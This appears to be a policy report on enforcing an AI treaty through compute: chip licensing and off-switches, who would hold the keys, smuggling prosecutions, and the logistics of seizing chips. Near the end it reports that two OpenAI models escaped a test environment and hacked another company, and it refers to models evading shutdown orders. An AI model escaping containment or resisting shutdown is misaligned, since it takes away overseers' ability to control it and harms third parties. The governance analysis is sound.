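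FlexHEGs could also destroy chips. Sensors would detect an attempt to open the enclosure and trigger the deletion of its secret keys. As an option, the same system would permanently disable the chip, for instance by blowing large numbers of microscopic fuses. A treaty body could not use this as a remote penalty, because Petrie and colleagues keep the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it from a distance. The tamper response is meant to deter an owner who has lost a licence from opening the enclosure.

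Permanent destruction makes false alarms expensive, because one enclosure might hold a whole rack of chips. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) also discusses two everyday problems. The enclosure has to let out as much as 1,200 watts of heat per chip without leaving a way in, and technicians can't open it to replace a failed part. A large enclosure might therefore need spare chips inside from the start.

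### Reversibility and readiness

Most of these measures are reversible, because the chip itself remains intact:

| Measure | Effect | Reversible? | Ansari's rating, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded off-switch | Essential circuits stop | Yes, with a new licence | Requires R&D |
| Firmware licence | Chip halts | Yes, with a new licence | Near-term on existing security features; requires R&D to withstand states |
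| Slowdown on expiry | Chip runs at a fraction of its speed | Yes, with a new licence | Requires R&D |
| Location lock | Chip stops or slows outside permitted areas | Yes, once it proves its location | Near-term for software checks; requires R&D for remote disablement |
| FlexHEG licence | Chip falls back to basic permitted uses | Yes, with a new licence | Requires R&D |
| FlexHEG tamper response | Chip can be destroyed | Deleted keys might be replaced, but a destroyed chip is lost | Requires R&D |

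Refusing a licence can be reversed only while someone can still issue a new one. If every copy of the signing key were lost, all the chips that depended on it would stop for good. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places.

Ansari's scale labels a mechanism "requires R&D" if it is technically plausible but has no working prototype, and "near-term" if it needs engineering but no fundamental research. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip controls, which would then take another four years to spread widely enough.

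Researchers have built some of the parts. According to *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, developers demonstrated an early FlexHEG prototype in November 2024, when such projects received about $4 million in funding. Ma and colleagues have tested their slowdown in simulation. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel identify individual chips by their hardware features, so a location check need not rely on a stored key. They re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, though only in small-scale tests. None of these projects has produced a commercial AI chip that stops when a treaty body withholds permission.

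Licensing is already an ordinary commercial practice. Ansari notes that Intel sells processors with features that customers can unlock later. But a government whose AI programme has just stopped has much more reason to break the lock than a customer who declines to pay for an extra feature. Ansari also points out that the H100's security features were meant to protect cloud customers from one another and do not protect the chip from someone with physical access to it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* recommends developing simpler licensing alongside FlexHEGs, which it treats as still conceptual.

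### How long a licence should last

When a treaty body refuses to renew a licence, the violator can keep computing until its current allowance runs out. At half their peak speed, 10,000 H100s perform about 8.5 × 10²³ FLOP a day. A violator that has just renewed a one-day licence therefore can't quite complete a prohibited run of 10²⁴ FLOP. With a one-week licence, it could perform up to 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, enough for almost six such runs.

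The amount is proportional to the number of chips and the length of the licence. This table gives the most that a violator could do after a refusal, as a multiple of 10²⁴ FLOP:

| Licence | 1,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.004 | 0.04 | 0.4 |
| 1 day | 0.09 | 0.9 | 9 |
| 1 week | 0.6 | 6 | 60 |
| 30 days | 2.6 | 26 | 260 |
| 90 days | 8 | 77 | 770 |

The last row matches the three-month interval that Petrie and colleagues give as an example for compulsory FlexHEG updates. In 90 days, 100,000 H100s could complete a training run about one and a half times the size of Grok 4's. Petrie and colleagues intend the interval to be adjustable, and a treaty of this kind would need a much shorter one.

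A licence would have to be shorter than a prohibited run to stop a violator from completing the whole run after being refused renewal. For 10,000 H100s, that means less than 28 hours. Even a licence that short might not stop a run already under way, because 10,000 chips could finish a run that is 90% complete in less than three hours.

A short licence also does little good if the decision to refuse renewal is slow. Suppose the authority keeps renewing licences while the accused state takes its five days to explain itself and inspectors take another day to reach the site. The cluster of 10,000 chips could then run for up to seven days after the complaint with one-day licences, or 13 days with one-week licences. Either is long enough to complete a prohibited run. Short licences would help most if the treaty body could suspend renewal as soon as it had credible evidence, as an interim freezing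 order would allow.

An owner might also try to save permission for later. Both of Petrie's designs limit this, because a chip loses the rest of its current allowance when it powers off. The authority would also have to keep owners from stockpiling unused licences, for example by asking for evidence that a chip had used its last licence before issuing another.

With short licences, even a brief connection failure could stop lawful chips, because they would shut down once their licences ran out. At the rate used earlier for a freezing order, each idle day for 100,000 H100-equivalents would waste about $3.4 million of capital. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that operators have time to restore the connection or send requests by satellite or courier. Short licences must also be renewed more often. In one calculation, Petrie assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each and two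 renewals a day, which would require the authority to issue two billion licences daily, or about 23,000 a second.

FlexHEGs might ease this conflict by using licences of different lengths for different work. A data centre could hold a month-long licence to run approved models and an hourly one for large training jobs. If the connection failed, the training would stop within an hour, but customers could keep using the approved models until the monthly licence expired.

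### Which adversaries the designs are meant to resist

Petrie designed the embedded off-switch mainly to resist a well-funded private group, such as a secret project with a $1 billion budget that wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips. A treaty violator would be a state, so the penalty would have to work in a harder case, where the violator openly tries to unlock the chips it holds.

Ansari divides adversaries into companies that want to avoid costs or reporting, well-resourced private groups, and states with specialised semiconductor laboratories. Ansari argues that protection against companies and private groups only has to make breaking the lock more expensive than complying, while protection against states should leave evidence of tampering that inspectors can find later, much as seals do at nuclear sites.

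That standard is better suited to detecting a breach than to punishing one. Before a ruling, evidence of tampering could prove that a state was cheating. After the ruling, everyone would already know about the breach, and the state might have expelled the inspectors. A lock used as a penalty would have to withstand a government working openly to break it.

Even if a state can restore disabled chips, the work might take long enough for the penalty to be effective. Ansari considers it implausible that even a state would work physically on thousands of chips one by one. A laboratory that could restore ten chips a day would need almost three years to restore 10,000, and by then they would have lost much of their value. But nobody knows how realistic that rate is. Petrie and Aarne think states could probably defeat the best secure enclosures available today, at a cost per device that is hard to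 estimate. If a state found a flaw that affected every chip of the same design, the delay could disappear. Petrie proposes putting several different types of security block in each chip to reduce that risk.

A state that makes its own chips could leave the switch out and, as Petrie and colleagues acknowledge, gradually escape the system by producing unrestricted chips again. To prevent this, a treaty would need inspectors in the factories who could compare sample chips with the agreed design. The problem would be most serious with China and the United States, whose companies design most of the world's AI chips.

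### Chips that already exist

The world probably has around 50 million H100-equivalents of AI chips, and none of them is known to have an off-switch that a treaty body could use. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding new hardware to all the leading designs would take one to four years. After that, older chips would remain useful for training frontier models for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If manufacturers began now, the change would be complete between the second half of 2030 and late 2034. Slower growth in chip production, which a treaty might well cause, would delay it further.

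Even that estimate is optimistic for a treaty with a low training limit, because chips too old for frontier training can still train a prohibited model. Suppose a state has 500,000 H100-equivalents with off-switches and 10,000 older H100s without them. Refusing its licences would remove 98% of its computing power. The older chips would need about 19 months for a training run the size of Grok 4's, but they could complete one of 10²⁴ FLOP in 28 hours.

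Engineers could add some controls to chips already in use. Besides firmware updates, Petrie and Aarne suggest replacing the card that connects a server to the network, plugging in a separate monitoring device, or enclosing a whole rack. These changes would be faster than waiting for new chips, but generally less secure. Engineers would also have to make them before the breach, because a state that had decided to break the treaty would be unlikely to let anyone install them.

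Under the MIRI draft, inspectors could check these additions in the monitored facilities where states keep their declared clusters. Inspectors could normally switch off those chips by hand, but a remote switch would still be useful if the state expelled them, because the chips' licences would run out after they left. Older chips in hidden clusters, which might include many smuggled chips, would have no such controls. To stop those chips, someone would have to find the building and cut its power or remove them.

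## Who would hold the off-switch

Whoever holds the secret key that signs operating licences decides which chips keep running. The engineers who design the locks have mostly left open who should hold it. Petrie treats the question as outside the scope of the embedded off-switch, but mentions domestic regulators and the members of an international agreement as candidates. The research agenda *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as open questions which new institution might run an international off-switch and when to use it. Scher and colleagues can postpone the choice because their proposed agreement would begin with human inspectors and develop on-chip controls later.

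A key-holder could itself break the treaty, use the key for its own purposes, lose the key, or disable chips because of a false accusation. Arrangements differ in how well they handle each of these risks.

### The manufacturer

Leaving the keys with the chipmaker would be the quickest arrangement to set up. Nvidia already signs the firmware for its processors, so a treaty body could send it a list of chips and ask it to stop renewing their licences. Slashdot describes a similar 2024 proposal in which a regulator would renew each chip's permission and the manufacturer would administer the system.

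This scheme would probably fail if the United States were the violator, because Washington could order Nvidia, an American company, to keep signing licences for American data centres. Nvidia could also use the licences to serve its own interests, by withholding them from customers who bought from a competitor or letting them expire on older chips to sell new ones. More likely, it would be slow to disable a large customer's chips, because buyers who feared a wrongful shutdown would look for another supplier. Nvidia would also have no intelligence service to check whether the treaty body's findings were true.

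Losing a key would eventually stop every chip that depended on it, and a thief who stole one could license any chip indefinitely, including a violator's. Theft is a realistic danger. In 2022 the hacking group Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia and leaked two of its code-signing certificates, which other criminals used to pass off malware as Nvidia software. Petrie suggests using a different key for each batch of chips, so that one theft would not unlock them all.

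### A single government

If the American government held the keys to every American-designed chip, it could disable other countries' chips without ever having to disable its own or an ally's. A country that lost its chips because of faulty intelligence could appeal only to the government that had made the mistake. Losing the keys would do as much damage as if a manufacturer had lost them, and foreign intelligence agencies would have a strong reason to steal them.

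Kellerman argues in *This Chip will Self-Destruct* that remote disabling would transfer enormous power to the United States, and doubts that the rest of the world would accept it. Recent events support this. In June 2026 the American government briefly blocked foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models. The same month Henna Virkkunen, a vice-president of the European Commission, presented plans to ensure that "nobody has a kill switch" over Europe's critical systems, as Chavez recounts in *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (2026). By 16 July Secretary of State Marco Rubio was instructing American diplomats to counter the idea that Washington can remotely disable technology abroad, according to The Next Web's *Marco Rubio tells US diplomats to play down fears* (2026). America's allies were reacting to a short interruption of a software service, and a permanent lock inside the chips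 would give them more to worry about.

### The host government

Each government could instead license the chips on its own territory. This would be easier for states to accept, and it would work against thieves, smugglers and companies that broke the law. But a government that was breaking the treaty could go on licensing its own chips.

The problem would extend to chips that a government claimed to have lost. A state could report that 10,000 chips had disappeared in transit and move them to a secret data centre. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, the international part of the FlexHEG study, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest that verifiably denying licences to missing chips could rebuild confidence. But if the host government alone held the key, other states would need a way to confirm that it was not secretly signing licences. One solution would be to require a second signature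 from the treaty body.

Aarne and Petrie distinguish between fixed rules, which restrict every chip in the same way, and discretionary enforcement, which lets an authority restrict particular users' chips largely as it chooses. Operating licences are discretionary, and Aarne and Petrie warn that a host government that issued them would gain substantially more power over individual users, which it could abuse. For example, it could shut down a company whose owner had criticised the president and call this treaty enforcement. A location lock is less open to abuse, because whoever runs the location servers can block an area but can't single out one owner's chips within it.

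Host-government keys would have the advantage of keeping mistakes within one country. A lost key would stop only that country's chips, and an owner whose chips the government had wrongly disabled could go to a local court, if the courts were independent.

### A quorum of states

Several states could share control by each holding a key. If n states hold keys and a licence needs k signatures, a chip stops when n − k + 1 of them refuse to sign. With five states, the possibilities include:

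| Signatures a licence needs | Refusals that stop a chip | Spare keys | Keys a thief must steal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 0 | 5 |

Aarne and Petrie suggest that a licence from any one of several major states could be enough to keep chips running. All of those states would have to agree before anyone's chips stopped, which protects against bullying and false findings. But a violator that held one of the keys could license itself, which would build the veto of the MIRI draft's Executive Council into the hardware. A thief could also unlock everything with one stolen key.

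If a licence needed all five signatures, no violator could license itself, but any one state could stop every chip in the world by refusing to sign. The loss of a single key could do the same. Aarne and Petrie see a similar danger in updates to the rules on FlexHEG chips, because a state could refuse to sign an update until the others met its demands. They suggest letting some fraction of the states extend the existing rules while negotiations continue. If that fraction were a majority and there were only three states or blocs, any two could refuse to sign and make demands of the third.

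A treaty could also exclude the host state from decisions about chips on its territory. Suppose chips in France needed signatures from three of the other four key-holders. France could not license its own chips, and any two refusals would stop them. Two governments would have to accept a false finding before it could stop the chips, which gives France some protection, though two rivals might accept it for other reasons. The same rule would let two states shut down the American AI industry, so the United States would probably reject it.

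In Petrie's example of two billion licences a day, computers would have to sign automatically for every chip on an approved list, because governments couldn't consider each licence separately. If the states couldn't agree on changes to the list, the outcome would depend on its rules. A violator's chips would keep running if removing them required a vote, while everybody's chips would stop if the list expired unless the states renewed it.

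### Mutual off-switches for the United States and China

Under a mutual arrangement, the United States and China would each sign the licences that chips in the other country need. This would let each country act against the other without its consent, whereas the Council in the MIRI draft lets each block action against itself.

The simplest form of mutual veto, according to Aarne and Petrie, would let each bloc of states disable much of the others' AI computing power. They don't expect states to use it regularly. It would be meant to give states that are behind in AI some leverage to negotiate for the leaders to slow down or share their technology. They compare it to mutual assured AI malfunction, a proposal by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang in which the threat of sabotage deters states from racing for dominance. With an off-switch, a state could stop a rival's project without hacking or bombing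 its data centres.

Such locks could give both countries considerable leverage. If every chip had one, China could stop about 36 million H100-equivalents in the United States, and the United States could stop about five million in China. At the rate used earlier for idle chips, a full shutdown would waste about $1.2 billion of American capital and $170 million of Chinese capital a day. It would also remove the American lead until the chips were switched back on. The United States might still accept if it feared a Chinese breakthrough or an uncontrolled race, but Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a state that expects to get ahead would give up a great deal under such guarantees.

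This arrangement deals better than the others with a violator that holds a key, because that key does not work on the violator's own chips. But the violator can retaliate. Suppose China trained a prohibited model on 10,000 chips and the United States responded by refusing licences for 50,000 Chinese chips. China could then stop 50,000 American chips, although the United States had broken no rule, and each side could go further. Washington might overlook a small breach to avoid this, so the threat to use the switch would be most credible against a breach serious enough to justify a general shutdown.

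Accidents would also be more dangerous. If the American signing servers failed, or someone destroyed their keys, Chinese chips would start shutting down and the Chinese government would have to decide whether it was under attack. A false finding of a violation could cause the same crisis. Longer licences would give the two governments more time to talk, but would also let a real violator keep computing for longer. FlexHEG chips that fell back to a minimum set of permitted uses would at least keep essential services running.

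The worst case is a state that secretly breaks the lock on its own chips and then refuses to sign for its rival's. Aarne and Petrie describe this danger for rule updates, and it applies equally to licences. Their model of when cheating pays helps to show how much it matters. They suppose that a state values winning an AI race at 1.5 times the existing balance of power, and that cheating first gives it a 75% chance of winning. If losing and catastrophe are both worth nothing, cheating pays when

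(1 − r) × 0.75 × 1.5 > 1,

where r is the risk that the race ends in catastrophe. Cheating therefore stops paying when the risk reaches about 11%, close to the 10% that Aarne and Petrie give.

A rival's off-switch would change the cheater's 75% chance of winning. If it reduced that chance to 60%, cheating would not be worthwhile even with no risk of catastrophe. But if the cheater had unlocked its own chips and could stop its rival's, its chance might rise to 95%, and cheating would be worthwhile at any risk of catastrophe below 30%. The 60% and 95% are only illustrative. A mutual off-switch could make an agreement more stable if neither side could break the locks, but much less stable if one side could. Aarne and Petrie think that an agreement based only on verification would probably be more stable than one whose rules the chips enforce, because a state that caught its rival cheating could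 respond immediately with its own unrestricted chips.

Both countries would also have to trust the locks. If American engineers designed the licensing circuit for Chinese chips, they could leave a flaw that let Washington restrict the chips in unexpected ways. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each chip could have two guarantee processors, one from each bloc, and lock down if their outputs differed. The second processor would make each chip more expensive. In their example, it raises the security overhead from 5% to 10%.

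### Nvidia, China and the Chip Security Act

No government has required an off-switch in AI chips, but the possibility has already caused a dispute. In May 2025 American lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act, a bill to detect the smuggling of advanced chips. Wccftech reported in *The US Could Tackle NVIDIA AI Chip Smuggling To China* that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and physicist who co-sponsors the bill, also had a plan to stop unlicensed chips from working.

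On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip it had designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export limits. The regulator cited American calls for tracking and a claim that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature, but it published no evidence that the H20 contained such a feature. Nvidia replied on 5 August with a blog post headed "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.", arguing that a built-in switch would be a single point of failure and a gift to hackers. The Chinese authorities still began to discourage companies from buying the H20. If an unproven suspicion could have that effect, China is unlikely to accept chips with a real switch under American control.

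The Chip Security Act would not create an off-switch, because it concerns where chips are and not whether they run. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in Rehman (2026), *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require that exported chips have a way to verify whether anyone has illegally diverted them. The department would choose the method, such as location signals from the chip or periodic audits. The bill's text also rules out requiring a kill switch, according to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*.

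The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026. It called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). But in November Foster said that Nvidia's representatives had reacted in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. The account comes from a supporter of the bill and covers only tracking, so it is not evidence that Nvidia would be willing or able to build an off-switch.

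Nvidia has since moved towards tracking. On 30 November it announced that it would require certain cloud providers outside the United States to verify where its chips are, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach the Chip Security Act and two other export bills to the annual defence bill. His was the last approval needed to include them, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act now has a good chance of becoming law. As of 4 December, congressional leaders had not released the final text.

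Foster wants to go further and intends to introduce a bill in the new year that would require advanced chips to have a licence to operate. A check would confirm the licence before a chip could connect. If the bill passed, the result would be close to the single-government arrangement, with the United States in control.

Another American bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would give the government power over AI models instead of chips. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it on 23 July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked another company. According to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous model, such as one that had evaded a shutdown order or caused at least ten deaths. Companies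 would have to build the technical means to comply, and could face fines of up to $20 million a day. Lieu, the incoming chair of the House Democratic caucus, wants Congress to enact these powers before the current session ends, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

The bill could help the United States control its own companies, but it would be of little use for enforcing a treaty like the MIRI draft. It would apply to companies with at least $500 million in annual AI revenue, and generally to models that took at least $100 million of computing power to develop. A prohibited run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 280,000 hours of H100 time and would cost less than $1 million at $3 an hour.

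### Chips made in China

A licensing scheme run by Western governments or companies would not cover chips that Chinese firms design and make. Huawei controls the firmware of its own AI chips, so Washington could not add a lock to them or refuse them a licence. The Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, which Epoch AI puts at 81,000 H100-equivalents, could complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about three and a half hours and one the size of Grok 4's in about ten weeks.

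American export policy is also reducing the number of Chinese-owned chips that an American licensing authority could disable. One of the bills attached to the defence package would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and Faisal reports that Nvidia has already stopped selling China the older H200. Supporters of the ban could answer that there is no need to disable chips that China never receives. Another of the bills would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment, which could slow China's production of replacements. Beijing denounced the measures in July, as Chow reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026).

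The penalty could cover Huawei's chips only if China built locks into them and gave foreigners some control over the keys. China has little reason to do this if Washington alone would hold the keys. Mutual off-switches would give China the same power over American chips in return. China might also accept a quorum if it held one of the keys, but it would probably insist on being able to license itself, which would protect it from the penalty.

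Even if China agreed, it could later go back to making chips without locks. Aarne and Petrie note that no state has a complete domestic supply chain for frontier chips, and suggest that countries could keep production spread out so that none could make unlocked chips alone. But China is trying to build a complete supply chain of its own, partly because of American export controls, so this safeguard may not be available for long.

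## Finding the chips and deciding who takes them

If a treaty body can't switch off a violator's chips remotely, someone has to go to the building where they are. This is straightforward for a declared data centre, because the address is known and inspectors may already be inside. It is much harder for a hidden cluster, because searchers first have to learn that the chips exist.

### Building an inventory

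A search for hidden chips can start with paperwork. Owners declare their chips to a register, manufacturers and distributors hand over their sales records, and investigators look into any chips that were sold but not declared. Scher and colleagues would collect several years of records from chip companies such as Nvidia and Huawei and from server makers such as Dell and Lenovo. Some chips will be missing because they broke and their owners threw them away. A violator could falsely claim the same about working chips, so it would help if governments bought broken ones and certified their destruction, as Scher and colleagues suggest.

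This method can reveal that many chips are missing, but it can't show that all of them are accounted for. China has perhaps five million H100-equivalents, so a 1% error in its records could hide 50,000 of them, enough for five clusters of 10,000. Smuggling makes the error larger. Scher and colleagues think smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China by late 2025, and Epoch AI's median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents. On paper, many of these chips belong to companies in Malaysia or Singapore.

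Investigators can also look for the building that houses the chips. Nvidia rates a server with eight H100s at up to 10.2 kilowatts, so 10,000 of the chips need about 13 megawatts before cooling. A site of that size usually has its own substation and gives off heat that satellites can detect. A hundred H100s need only about 130 kilowatts, roughly what an office building might use. A violator could also hide a larger cluster inside a factory that already uses a lot of power, such as an aluminium smelter, which can draw several hundred megawatts. An extra 13 megawatts there would be hard to notice. Scher and colleagues would therefore send inspectors to smelters and desalination plants.

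They rate the search methods separately for governments searching their own territory and for outsiders checking on those governments. This table gives their timetable, counted from the day the agreement takes effect, and the methods they consider very useful to outsiders. It leaves out the owners' declarations, which a violator would falsify.

| H100-equivalents in the cluster | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Registered by | Methods very useful to outsiders |
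|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 | Sales records, inspections, satellites, power use, whistleblowers |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 | All of these, and black-market monitoring |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Sales records, inspections, black-market monitoring, whistleblowers |
| 100 | 4 months | Day 100 | Sales records, inspections, black-market monitoring, whistleblowers |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Sales records, black-market monitoring, whistleblowers |
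| 1 | 32 years | Never | None |

For clusters of 10,000 chips or fewer, each deadline falls at about the time the cluster could complete a prohibited run. A search that kept to the schedule would find most of these clusters just in time. But the ratings are the judgement of Scher and colleagues, and nobody has tried such a search. The timetable also depends on the police in each country wanting to find the chips. If the government is hiding them, outsiders have to search without police help, and satellites and electricity data are of little use for finding clusters below about 1,000 chips.

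Scher and colleagues expect authorities to register most of the world's chips within days, because a few very large sites hold most of them. They base this on the sizes of known AI supercomputers. But a violator would choose sites small enough to be hard to detect. It could divide 10,000 chips among a hundred buildings, although the slower connections between buildings would slow training and more people would know about the chips.

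The people involved in a small cluster may be the best source of information about it. Even a secret project needs researchers, electricians, cooling engineers and suppliers, and any of them could report it. An Iranian opposition group publicly revealed the enrichment site at Natanz in 2002, before international inspectors had visited it. Informants in an authoritarian state would risk prison or worse, so a treaty might have to offer them and their families safety abroad. Police can also pose as buyers or sellers to catch smugglers, but Scher and colleagues would limit each government to running such operations in its own territory, since running them in another country would infringe that country's sovereignty.

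An inspector can be fooled even in the right building. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers from an American manufacturer in 2024 and 2025, and secretly sent many of them to China. Prosecutors allege that the conspirators then filled a warehouse with thousands of nonworking dummy servers. The manufacturer was Super Micro, whose compliance team recorded 2,107 servers in an August 2025 audit, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*. That December, before a Commerce Department inspection, a camera recorded a broker and others using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers between machines. The broker, Willy Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in November 2026.

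Treaty inspectors would therefore need to test the hardware as well as count servers and read labels. They could pick machines at random, switch them on and time a calculation that only a genuine AI chip could finish quickly. This would expose a dummy within minutes, but only if the host let inspectors touch the equipment.

### What police have seized so far

Governments have already seized AI chips from alleged smugglers, but not from states. The United States has required licences for exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and its police can seize chips that someone tries to export illegally.

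The best-known case is Operation Gatekeeper, which American authorities announced in December 2025. According to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Alan Hsu and his Texas company pleaded guilty to smuggling. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. Prosecutors also accuse a New York businessman of sending chips to American warehouses, where workers replaced Nvidia's labels with labels for an invented brand, "SANDKYAN", and prepared the chips for export as generic computer parts. The Commerce Department's export enforcement office, Homeland Security Investigations and the FBI investigated.

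The United States seized over $50 million in Nvidia technology and cash, but the announcement doesn't give the number of chips. The Wire China reports that Hsu agreed to pay $55.6 million in one order for 300 circuit boards holding 800 H100s and 1,600 H200s, or about $23,000 per chip. At that price, $50 million would buy around 2,200 chips, though some of the seized money was cash. That many chips would provide about 0.3% of the computing power that smugglers have brought into China, based on Epoch AI's median estimate.

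The other main cases are similar. In a Florida case, four people used a supposed property company to send chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025). Police disrupted two later shipments. In August 2026, prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people, including an Nvidia manager, over the export of servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips. ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026) reports that 50 of the servers went through Indonesia, eight through Japan and Hong Kong, and 16 directly to China.

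In October 2026 the FBI and other agencies brought a case against Greg Lui, the owner of EarthMade Computer, a Californian company. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) describes false paperwork and shipments through third countries. Kovar's *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (2026) describes one alleged transaction in which Lui bought 27 servers for about $7.6 million and shipped them to Kuala Lumpur. An associate later told a Malaysian official that the servers had gone to a buyer based in China.

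| Case | Exported | Stopped | What became of the stopped hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida, November 2025 | 400 A100s | 50 H200s and ten supercomputers with H100s | Prosecutors seek forfeiture of the H200s |
| Operation Gatekeeper, December 2025 | Part of a total of at least $160 million | Over $50 million, including cash | Not announced |
| Super Micro servers, March 2026 | At least $510 million in servers | None announced | – |
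| Taiwan, August 2026 | 74 servers | 56 servers | Still in Taiwan in August |
| EarthMade, October 2026 | Over $300 million in servers | None known | – |

Many of these figures are allegations that no court has tested. If they are roughly right, the exports were much larger than the seizures. At the usual eight chips per server, the 56 servers in Taiwan would contain 448 chips, or a little over 1,000 H100-equivalents. The $510 million in servers allegedly reached China between late April and mid-May 2025. At the price Lui paid, that would be about 1,800 servers with some 14,500 chips. Even if they were all H100s, they could complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 19 hours.

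Police can sometimes act before any hardware moves. The Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* concerns three people who allegedly tried to buy millions of dollars' worth of chips from a Californian company and ship them to China through Thailand. They never got the chips. Such policing would be useful under a treaty, because a violator that had lost its chips would try to buy more.

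None of this shows that anyone could take chips from a state. The American and Taiwanese authorities acted on their own territory, under their own law and against people who could not resist them. They have not reported recovering any chips that had reached China. The FBI alleges that Lui sold technology worth hundreds of millions of dollars to the Chinese government. American police could arrest Lui in California, but they had no way to collect the servers from the buyer. Even arresting people abroad can be difficult, including in places friendly to the United States. Steven Chang, one of the three defendants in the Super Micro case, is still at large, and EconoTimes reports that prosecutors say he is in Taiwan.

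### Removing 10,000 accelerators

Suppose a state does let someone in to take 10,000 accelerators. In Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a widely used system, each rack holds 72 of them, so they would fill 139 racks. Hewlett Packard Enterprise's version weighs 1.36 tonnes per rack, according to the company, which brings the total to about 190 tonnes without the separate pumps and network cabinets. Each rack draws around 120 kilowatts, and liquid running through it removes most of the heat.

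The team would first cut the power, which takes minutes. At half their peak speed, 10,000 of these chips could complete a prohibited run in about 11 hours, so the team should not leave them running while it waits for the trucks. Technicians would then close off each rack's cooling pipes, drain the liquid, disconnect the cables and wheel the rack to a loading dock. The floors and ramps along the way would have to bear the rack's weight.

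Manufacturers do not publish a standard time for this work. If each rack took four people four hours, the job would take about 2,200 hours of labour. Ten crews working around the clock could finish in 56 hours, which would require 120 people in three shifts. If each packed rack weighed 1.7 tonnes, 13 trucks carrying 20 tonnes each or two Boeing 747-8 freighters could move them all.

A team in a hurry could leave the racks behind and take only the trays that hold the accelerators. Each rack has 18 of these trays, which slide out from the front. If a pair of technicians needed ten minutes per tray, 20 pairs could remove all 2,500 or so in 21 hours. The violator would keep the racks and cooling equipment, but the accelerators are much harder to replace. Rushed work might damage the accelerators, which matters if the treaty body intends to give them back.

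Older hardware is lighter but comes in more pieces. Ten thousand H100s would fill 1,250 of Nvidia's eight-chip servers, each weighing 130 kilograms. The servers are air-cooled, so nobody would need to drain them.

The number of chips to be removed also depends heavily on the unit used in the order. A GB200 accelerator is about 2.5 H100-equivalents, so an order to remove 10,000 H100-equivalents would cover only 4,000 GB200s, in 56 racks. The imaginary state with 510,000 H100-equivalents would have to give up 97% of them, or about 2,700 such racks, to lengthen its breakout time to a year. Removing them would take the same ten crews a month and a half of continuous work and about 250 truckloads.

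### Who could carry it out

Five groups might do this work, and they differ most in whether they could get into the building:

| Who takes the chips | Legal access | People | Risk of resistance | Realistic case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The violator's own police, with foreign observers | Full, under national law | Plenty | Low if the government is sincere | A company broke the rules, or the government has agreed to settle |
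| International inspectors | Only with the host's consent | Few | The host can refuse entry or expel them | Supervising a surrender |
| Customs officers in transit states | Full, for goods passing through | Enough for selected shipments | Low | New chips on their way to the violator |
| The data-centre operator | Already inside | Technical staff on site | Low until the host government objects | Chips that the violator rents from a foreign company |
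| Foreign forces | Usually none without consent, a Security Council mandate or a claim of self-defence | Plenty for a raid, though few know the equipment | High | A ship at sea, or a site held by an armed group |

The violator's own police are the obvious choice to take the chips, even though it seems odd to ask a state to punish itself. They have the manpower and know the country, and a company's guards are unlikely to fight them. Foreign observers would check serial numbers, watch the exits and travel with the trucks. Ten crews on each of three shifts, with one observer per crew, would need 30 observers, and 13 trucks with two observers each would need another 26, for a total of 56. The police might hand over old or broken chips while the best ones disappear, so the observers would have to test the hardware before it left.

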